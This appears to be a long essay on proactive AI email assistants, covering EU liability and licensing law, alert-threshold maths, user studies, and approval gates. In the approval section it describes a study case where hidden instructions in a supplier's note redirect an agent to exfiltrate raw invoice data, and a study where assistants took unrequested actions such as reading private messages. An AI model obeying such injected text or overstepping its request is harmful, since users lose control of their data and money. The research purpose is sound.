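Article 6 of the European Union's text allows compensation for only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally. Recital 24 adds that "pure economic loss", privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. These rules apply as follows to mistakes an assistant could make with Ana's mail.

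| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| She misses the scan and her illness gets worse | Possibly, as personal injury, including lost income |
| The assistant deletes private photos from her files | Probably, unless she can restore them free of charge |
| She pays the fake invoice | No, purely financial |
| She loses the right to contest a tax demand | No, purely financial |
| Her insurer won't pay because the policy lapsed | Probably not, since the missing payout is a financial loss |
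| A colleague learns about her scan | No, though data-protection law may help |

The directive therefore does not cover most of what a brief deals with. It leaves national contract and negligence law in place, so Ana could still sue over the invoice under those laws, but for negligence she would normally have to prove fault.

Even the missed scan raises a difficulty, because Recital 13 distinguishes software, which is a product, from information, which isn't. An Austrian newspaper printed a health tip that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the author meant minutes, and a reader was hurt. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. No court has decided whether the same applies to an assistant's brief. A provider would argue that a wrong date in a brief is also information. Ana's lawyer would reply that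 the hospital's information was correct and the software corrupted it. That reply seems stronger if the assistant garbled the date than if it gave an opinion that Ana could postpone the scan.

If a brief does count as the software's behaviour, several rules favour Ana:

- **Warnings.** Recital 31 makes clear that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so "can make mistakes" on the sign-up page isn't a defence by itself.
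- **Caps.** Under Article 15, a contract can't limit liability to the injured person. A $100 cap would have no effect on a covered claim.
- **Outsiders.** A third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a hostile email exploited a defect in the assistant and led it to delete her files, the provider would still owe her the full amount.
- **Purpose.** For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, a court must consider whether it failed at that. A company that advertises an assistant as a safeguard against forgotten appointments invites the comparison.

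Ana must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and that technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. Without these powers, she would have little chance of showing why a model missed one email. The provider can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, and it can seek lower damages if she was partly at fault. The main dispute in such cases may become whether a user is at fault for trusting a brief without opening the email.

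A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with financial losses. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and argues for a renewed European approach.

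### Advice that needs a licence

Clients who get bad medical, financial or legal advice from a human professional can usually seek help from a regulator. Doctors and lawyers need a licence, often carry insurance, and can lose the right to practise. Whether these rules apply depends mostly on whether someone only points to a message or also advises what to do about it.

Under EU law, software that its maker intends to diagnose, monitor or treat a disease is a medical device and must pass checks before sale. A program that repeats an appointment time has no medical purpose. A company can avoid these rules by declaring that its assistant isn't for diagnosis, but that declaration would be harder to defend if the assistant's daily brief commented on test results.

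EU rules define investment advice as a personal recommendation about financial instruments such as shares or funds. "Move your spare savings into this fund" probably counts, while a reminder that a credit card bill is due does not. A firm that gives investment advice needs authorization and must check that the investment suits the client. An assistant with ten years of Ana's email might know more about her finances than a human adviser would, but its maker has none of the adviser's duties if it isn't authorized.

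Rules on legal advice vary most from country to country. US states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers. In the UK, giving immigration advice professionally without the required qualification or registration is a crime. Regulators also act against exaggerated claims. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without ever testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

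The boundary is hard to maintain in practice. The assistant has to interpret a legal deadline to tell Ana "Reply by Wednesday of next week", and it judges how much the tax letter matters when it ranks it below a parcel delivery. If it avoided all such judgments, it could only forward her mail.

OpenAI's usage policy deals with this by forbidding people to use the service for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, as the AI-critical newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 reported in 2025. When people worried that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions, OpenAI's Karan Singhal replied that the rule wasn't new and the model's behaviour hadn't changed. So the model may still give the advice, while the user breaks the rule by relying on it alone. This is even odder with a proactive assistant, because Ana may receive tailored legal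 advice she didn't ask for.

### Should providers pay without fault?

Members of the European Parliament argued over AI liability in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, saying that nobody calls such a charger innovative and its manufacturer has to pay. Socialist members also want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The act imposes duties and fines but gives no compensation to someone in Ana's position. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework, though only for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

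The case for strict liability is that only the provider can do much about the errors. It can measure misses across millions of inboxes, fix the cause once for everybody, and spread the cost of the remaining mistakes through its price. Ana can't see what her brief omitted, let alone prove that an engineer was careless. The European Union's directive calls liability without fault "the sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern technology. Having to pay for misses would also give the provider a strong reason to count them.

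A brief has one reader, and the provider knows who she is, so lawyers' usual objection to liability for purely financial loss is weak here. The objection is that one careless statement could create debts to an unlimited number of strangers.

The opponents can make a better argument from the invented figures used earlier. If the assistant has 95% recall and the user catches half of its misses, the user still loses about $1,640 a year. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. A provider that had to cover every loss would have to raise the price roughly sevenfold or withdraw the product, even though it leaves Ana $160 better off before the subscription fee and a good deal better off once her time is counted. Courts wouldn't account for this overall benefit, because they examine one loss at a time. If Ana sued over the letter that the assistant missed and she would have noticed by herself,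 nobody would deduct the loss she avoided because the assistant noticed an expired card that she had missed.

Strict liability for misses could also make briefs worse. A company that pays for every omission but not for false alarms can protect itself by listing everything. A user who expects compensation also has less reason to check for omissions, though money does little to make up for an untreated illness or a deportation.

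These objections apply mainly to omissions. They are much weaker when the assistant sends a payment, deletes a file or changes Thursday to Tuesday in a message it was only supposed to repeat. Such errors leave a record, a company can't avoid them by making the list longer, and the user didn't cause them by reading less. A sensible rule might make providers pay for these errors without proof of fault, including for financial loss. For omissions, it might make them pay only if they had been careless, for example by never measuring how often their assistant misses a deadline.

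## When the assistant should speak, ask or stay silent

Whether a provider has been careless about misses depends partly on when its assistant should have spoken. Research on this question still builds on Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a Microsoft paper about software in which either the user or the program can start an action.

### LookOut and its rule

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that turned emails into calendar entries in Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked the user, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. When it couldn't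 work out the day, it showed the likely week instead of guessing. If the user ignored its question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Horvitz derives the choice between acting and waiting from four outcomes: the software acts or doesn't, and the user wants it to or doesn't. He gives each outcome a value, weights the values by probability, and picks the option with the higher expected value. For an alert, this comes down to two costs. C_false is what the user loses through a needless alert, and C_miss is what they lose if the assistant says nothing about an item that matters. If p is the probability that the item matters, alerting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when

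p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a needless alert costs Ana $0.50 worth of attention and missing her scan would cost her $500. The assistant should then mention the hospital's email if the chance that it matters is at least 0.50 / 500.50, or about one in a thousand.

Other messages have very different thresholds. The figures below are invented, and the third column includes only what Ana loses if the assistant says nothing today.

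| Message | Needless alert | Silence today | Alert if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance lapses at midnight | $0.50 | $5,000 | 0.01% |
| Scan moved to tomorrow | $0.50 | $500 | 0.1% |
| Meeting on Tuesday | $0.50 | $20 | 2.4% |
| Tax letter, nine days left | $0.50 | $10 | 4.8% |
| Friend's pregnancy, on a phone that colleagues can see | $50 | $1 | 98% |

The threshold for an alert about the tax letter is fairly high because tomorrow's brief can still include the letter, but the threshold falls as the deadline approaches. The threshold is highest for the friend's news because an unwanted alert would do far more harm than silence.

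The fake invoice requires two calculations, because the possible harm from an alert depends on its wording. If the brief calls the invoice a bill and Ana pays it, she might lose $2,000, while ignoring a genuine bill might cost her a $40 late fee. The assistant should therefore be about 98% sure that the invoice is genuine before calling it a bill. If the brief instead says that a stranger is asking for money, Ana loses only a few seconds reading it.

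The harm from an unwanted interruption also varies during the day. Horvitz notes that it is greater when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. If an alert during a meeting costs Ana $5, the threshold for the scan rises from 0.1% to 1%.

The assistant can also ask, so it needs two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. Suppose it could decline the Tuesday meeting for Ana. Declining against her wishes would cost $50, not declining when she wanted to would cost $10, and asking would cost $1 whatever she answered. The assistant should stay silent if the probability that she wants to decline is below 10%, ask if it is between 10% and 98%, and act if it is above 98%. If the action were a $5,000 payment, and a mistake would lose the full amount, the upper threshold would be 99.98%, so the assistant should nearly always ask before paying.

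### Sixty alerts a day

If a miss costs $500, the 0.1% threshold would flood Ana with alerts. In the earlier calculation, she received 60 messages a day and 1 in 100 was important. An average message therefore has a 1% chance of being important, which is ten times the threshold, so an assistant that couldn't tell her messages apart would have to alert her to all 60. To leave one out, it would have to be 99.9% sure that the message didn't matter. Checking whether its estimates are that good would take many thousands of messages, since only about one in a thousand at the threshold would be important.

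The rule wrongly assumes that each alert costs the same and that Ana reads them all. Under those assumptions, sending all 60 alerts makes sense, because they cost about $30 a day and the important messages among them are worth about $300. But suppose she reads 95% of her alerts when she gets about four a day, and only half when she gets 60. She would then read 93% of the important messages if the assistant sent four alerts with 98% recall, but only 50% if it sent everything.

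One remedy is an attention budget, a limit on how many times a day the assistant may interrupt the user. The assistant multiplies each item's probability by the harm of missing it and sends the items that score highest. This only requires ranking the items roughly correctly, which is much easier than distinguishing a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. The budget should be a maximum, because an assistant that treats it as a quota will send trivia on quiet days.

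Grouping items into one brief lowers the cost of each. A line in a brief that Ana is already reading might cost her $0.05 instead of the $0.50 for a separate interruption, so the brief can include items that are less likely to be useful. Grouping also helps when several messages concern one problem. The scan and the meeting belong in a single entry because Ana has to resolve the clash between them.

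Both remedies can still leave out something serious on a busy day. A safer approach for a few serious categories, such as court dates, medical appointments, tax deadlines and the end of insurance cover, is a fixed rule that the brief must mention any change, whatever its score and however full the brief is. This rule would be especially useful in products built for other purposes, such as work. According to *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026), the preview may misjudge what is urgent, and Duet treats personal errands, such as booking tickets, as less urgent because it is designed around work. Three of the four messages that Ana needs to act on are personal.

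Fraudsters can exploit fixed rules. If the assistant always mentions messages from a tax office in its daily advice, a fraudster who knows this will pretend to be the tax office. The rule should therefore apply only when the software can verify the sender's address, and other messages that claim to be from the tax office should appear with a warning.

### A week with Coco

A fixed threshold can't suit everybody, so researchers have tried to build assistants that learn each user's preferences. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant developed mainly at Nvidia. A model on the user's computer processes screenshots, records what the user is doing, and repeatedly decides whether to offer help.

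Coco learns from the user's reactions, counting accepted suggestions as right and rejected ones as wrong. These signals alone would teach it to stay silent, since it can't be rejected if it suggests nothing. Coco therefore also searches its notes for times when the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and counts its silence just beforehand as a mistake.

In the study, published in November 2026, ten people used Coco for a week while working normally. The researchers collected three kinds of event:

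- a thumbs-up on a suggestion, which they counted as a success;
- a thumbs-down, or dismissing a suggestion without opening it, which they counted as a false alarm;
- a direct request for help while Coco was silent, which they used as a stand-in for a miss.

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Coco's average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, Coco scored zero for six of the ten participants because it gave them no useful suggestions. All six later received some they rated as helpful.

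By the second day, an author's own copy of Coco treated a visible "TODO" as a sign that help might be welcome. By the fifth day, it had learned to help when the author was filling in a TODO and to stay silent when the author was only scrolling through the document.

This is a promising result, but the score probably overstates how well Coco did. As Shao and colleagues acknowledge, people may want help without asking for it, and the study doesn't count the times Coco failed to offer it. Everyone also used the version that learned, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to it.

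F1 also weights a miss and a false alarm equally, although the harm they cause differs by a factor of 1,000 for Ana's scan. In a separate test with simulated users, learning raised one small model's recall from 17% to 49% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 25%. The extra false alarms are well worth accepting if the items are insurance policies, but not if they are formatting tips. The benefit also varied widely between users. The model's F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for a persona labelled "eager hands-on", but only from 0.18 to 0.21 for one labelled "reserved draft".

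Learning from dismissals is risky for a mail assistant because people dismiss things that matter. If Ana swipes away three insurance reminders because she is busy, the assistant may conclude that she doesn't want them. Coco's remedy of looking back for missed opportunities also works less well with mail. When a user is stuck on a spreadsheet, the problem is visible on the screen, but an unanswered tax letter may have no visible effect until the penalty arrives.

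### Interruptions in the middle of something

People often object to the timing of unrequested help more than to its content. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people who tested PEARL, an AI helper for a game, complained that it interrupted them. They rarely objected to what it said, and several liked its explanations when they had asked for them.

Most participants in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) thought the assistant SpotMe intervened at appropriate moments, with 13 of 16 rating it 5 to 7 on this measure. Some still found its help premature and others wanted it sooner, depending on how far they had got in their own reasoning. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) similarly found that good timing depended on what a writer was trying to do at that moment. Suggestions felt less intrusive when they appeared at the edge of the screen and faded away.

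Current models seem more likely to speak too early than too late, at least in group chats, according to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026). Horvitz avoided this in LookOut by basing its delay on how long people looked at a message before they scheduled anything. He measured this time and found that it rose with the message's length and then levelled off.

All of these studies concern people in the middle of a task. A morning brief largely avoids interrupting Ana because she chooses when to read it. Alerts later in the day can interrupt her, so an assistant should hold them for the next brief unless waiting would leave her worse off. Her insurance warning can't wait past midnight, but almost everything else in her inbox can wait a few hours.

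### What people do with an assistant's silence

People check less once an assistant has a good record. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, applies to an aid's silence as well as its advice. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid.

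Wrong advice from an AI can mislead even people who have been trained in using AI. In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave doctors who had taken a course on AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained no deliberate errors.

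Scepticism doesn't remove the influence of AI advice either. People in *First Impressions* (2026) saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and generally said they trusted the reviews more. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they said it was. The researchers conclude that warnings meant to make users more sceptical may not help, because these users were already sceptical and didn't realize how much the summary had affected them. A notice saying "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of Ana's brief would probably have the same weakness.

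Some designs make people think before they accept an AI's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such designs in a writing task. Participants were generally worse at judging the AI's work when it contained planted errors than when it was sound, which suggests that they accepted it by default.

### Checking for something that isn't there

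A wrong line in a brief gives Ana something to check. If it lists her scan for Thursday, she may remember the hospital mentioning a change, or open the email to find the room number and see the new date. If the brief omits the scan, nothing in it prompts her to check.

Software also has difficulty noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI checkers on pairs of notes from medical consultations, one complete and one with a single flaw. They measured how often a checker scored the flawed note lower, where guessing would give 0.5. Eight checker designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was a false or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or having the checkers vote didn't make them usefully better.

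The checker did better when it first listed the facts from the consultation, then looked for each one in the note. This replaces "is anything missing?", which doesn't tell the model what to look for, with questions it can answer from the note, such as "does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" Even so, the better of two methods built this way caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones.

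The gap between catching plain errors and catching omissions may be smaller for people than for software. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing notes caught both about equally often. But those physicians had set out to review a note, so the result may not apply to Ana, who reads her brief over breakfast to avoid reviewing her mail.

The listing method could still improve Ana's brief. Before sending it, the assistant could list every date, deadline and request in the new mail and account for each one, either in the brief or in a record of what it left out. It could also report on a few standing subjects every day, even when it finds nothing. If it missed her scan, the brief would then read "Health: no changes", and Ana would have some chance of noticing the error because she is expecting a scan this week.

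### A brief that Ana can check

If Monday is 7 December and the tax office dated its letter 16 November, a brief that takes this evidence into account might read as follows.

- **Scan: Tuesday 8 December, 10 a.m.** The hospital's email today gives this time. Your calendar still says Thursday. It clashes with a meeting your colleague has just set. *Open email*
- **Car insurance ends at midnight tonight.** The insurer's email says your card has expired. *Open email*
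- **Tax office: reply by Wednesday 16 December.** This counts 30 days from the date on the letter. *Open letter*
- **Request for money from a sender you have never paid.** Check by phone before paying. *Show sender's address*
- **Left out:** one personal message. **Not read:** one scanned attachment.

The links let Ana easily check a line she doubts, but they don't reveal items the assistant left out, and she probably won't open a link beside a line that looks plausible. Quoted dates help more because she sees them without clicking. Ordinary software can also confirm that a quoted date appears in the email. This catches dates the model made up, but not dates that a later email has changed.

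The assistant notes uncertainty in the brief only where it can say what is uncertain. The tax entry gives the assumption behind the date, so Ana can correct the date if the period legally starts on another day. Putting "This may be inaccurate" beside every entry would not help her decide which ones to check. A percentage would be more informative only if about 90% of the items the assistant marked "90%" turned out to be right, and few users could check that.

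The last line is the most useful protection against misses and among the easiest to provide, because a program can record which attachments failed to open and which accounts disconnected without a model's judgment. It also doesn't reveal the friend's secret, since a colleague who glances at Ana's phone learns only that she has a personal message. On a day with 60 messages, though, "left out: 55" is too many to look through. Grouping them by sender would let her spot the tax office in a few seconds.

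The brief gives the tax office deadline but includes no advice on whether to accept the tax demand or whether the scan could wait. On high-stakes matters, pointing to a message is safer than advising on it because a pointer is much easier to check. A person who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with imperfect advice than with none, but they can ask for it, and when they ask they are paying attention to the answer.

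### Approval gates and approval fatigue

An assistant that can act needs to do more than read carefully. Anthropic says Duet checks with the user before it acts on their behalf. In outgoing messages, it shares health details only with explicit consent and never shares passwords. Work, an agent from the French company Mistral, needs approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* lists accepting an invitation as an example, so Work would have to ask Ana before agreeing to the Tuesday meeting.

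An outright bar works even when people aren't paying attention. This is an advantage over an approval gate, because the evidence suggests that people don't check very carefully what they approve.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one of their examples, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

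Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| That, plus the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
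| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the advantage of the last screen over the log is uncertain because the plausible range for the difference includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas nearly all requests in real use are fine, so people would probably be less alert in real use.

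For the fake invoice, the assistant could ask "Pay this invoice?" or "Pay a company you have never paid, using account details from an email that arrived today?" The second question takes longer to read. At 20 approvals a day, Ana would spend about 13 minutes on the slowest screen in the table and about five on the fastest, so she might well prefer the fastest, even though it protects her least.

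Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less and less thought as they accumulate. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that handle files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without any prompts. Some were avoiding hundreds of prompts per session. The reports came from people who had trouble, so the figure doesn't show how common the habit is among all users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. An assistant that loosened its own permissions because Ana had said yes 50 times could be wrong to infer that she trusts it more.

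*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether letting people set rules in advance helps them control an assistant. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve each action. Another saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them. The third group began by setting rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

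The group that set rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that had to approve every action and 54% for the group with the AI reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they mostly said yes when asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 74% of those in the rules group who saw the request agreed, compared with 35% in the group that had to approve every action.

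Fatigue can't fully explain this, because the group with rules saw fewer prompts. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups also aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan added some participants to the group with rules after random assignment ended, and only people who had chosen "ask" saw a given request. Not every approval was a mistake. The assistant asked 31 people in the group with rules about calling the airport to confirm the flight. All of them agreed, and many users would be glad of the call.

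Only the "never" rules reliably stopped anything, blocking 31 actions without asking. It makes sense for Ana to use "never" for actions she can't imagine wanting, such as deleting mail permanently or paying a new recipient, and to let the assistant do easily reversible things, such as adding a calendar entry, without asking. That would leave few enough prompts for her to read.

The user can also approve a whole plan in advance. Anthropic offers this in its programming tool Claude Code, where the user reviews and edits the intended steps before any of them happen. This suits work whose steps are predictable. It would not have caught the problem with the auditor's file, which arose while the agent was carrying out a reasonable plan to send a summary.

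How often an assistant asks partly depends on its training. Anthropic rewards Claude for pausing in ambiguous situations. It found that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often on the complex ones. An assistant therefore can't rely on the user to step in when a task gets difficult.

### Corrections and clicks

Users can correct an assistant as well as approve its actions. OpenAI's Pulse let people rate each card, request topics by 10 p.m. for the next morning, and view or delete their past feedback. Seeing past feedback is useful because a careless thumbs-down could still be affecting the brief months later.

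Misses need a different kind of correction. One option is a button in the mailbox labelled "this should have been in my brief", which Ana could press when she came across the tax letter. Another is to show her a few omitted messages each week. Choosing the ones that came closest to making the list would work much better than picking at random. The assistant from the earlier calculation leaves out about 20,600 messages a year, of which four matter, so a random check of five a week would find a miss about once in 20 years.

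The companies have reasons to learn from clicks instead. When it retired Pulse, OpenAI cited "strong engagement" with tasks as a sign that people valued having a place for proactive work. That may be true, but engagement is a poor measure of how useful a brief is. On a quiet morning, the best brief is one line that Ana reads and doesn't tap. A brief with five intriguing suggestions would get more taps and waste more of her time. The incentive to learn from clicks is stronger for a company that earns a commission on purchases, as Meta plans to with Muse.

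The $0.50 that a needless alert costs Ana doesn't appear in the company's accounts. If C_false is zero, the alert rule's threshold is also zero, and every alert with any chance of a click is worth sending to the company's users. The company also has reasons to send fewer alerts, since irritated users leave and each background check costs money. But users who leave because of too many alerts do so months later, while the clicks show up the same day.

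LookOut let users set the cost of each outcome or the two thresholds. Few people would want to type in dollar amounts, but choosing between "only what can't wait" and "anything that might matter" would serve much the same purpose, especially if Ana could choose separately for health, money and work.
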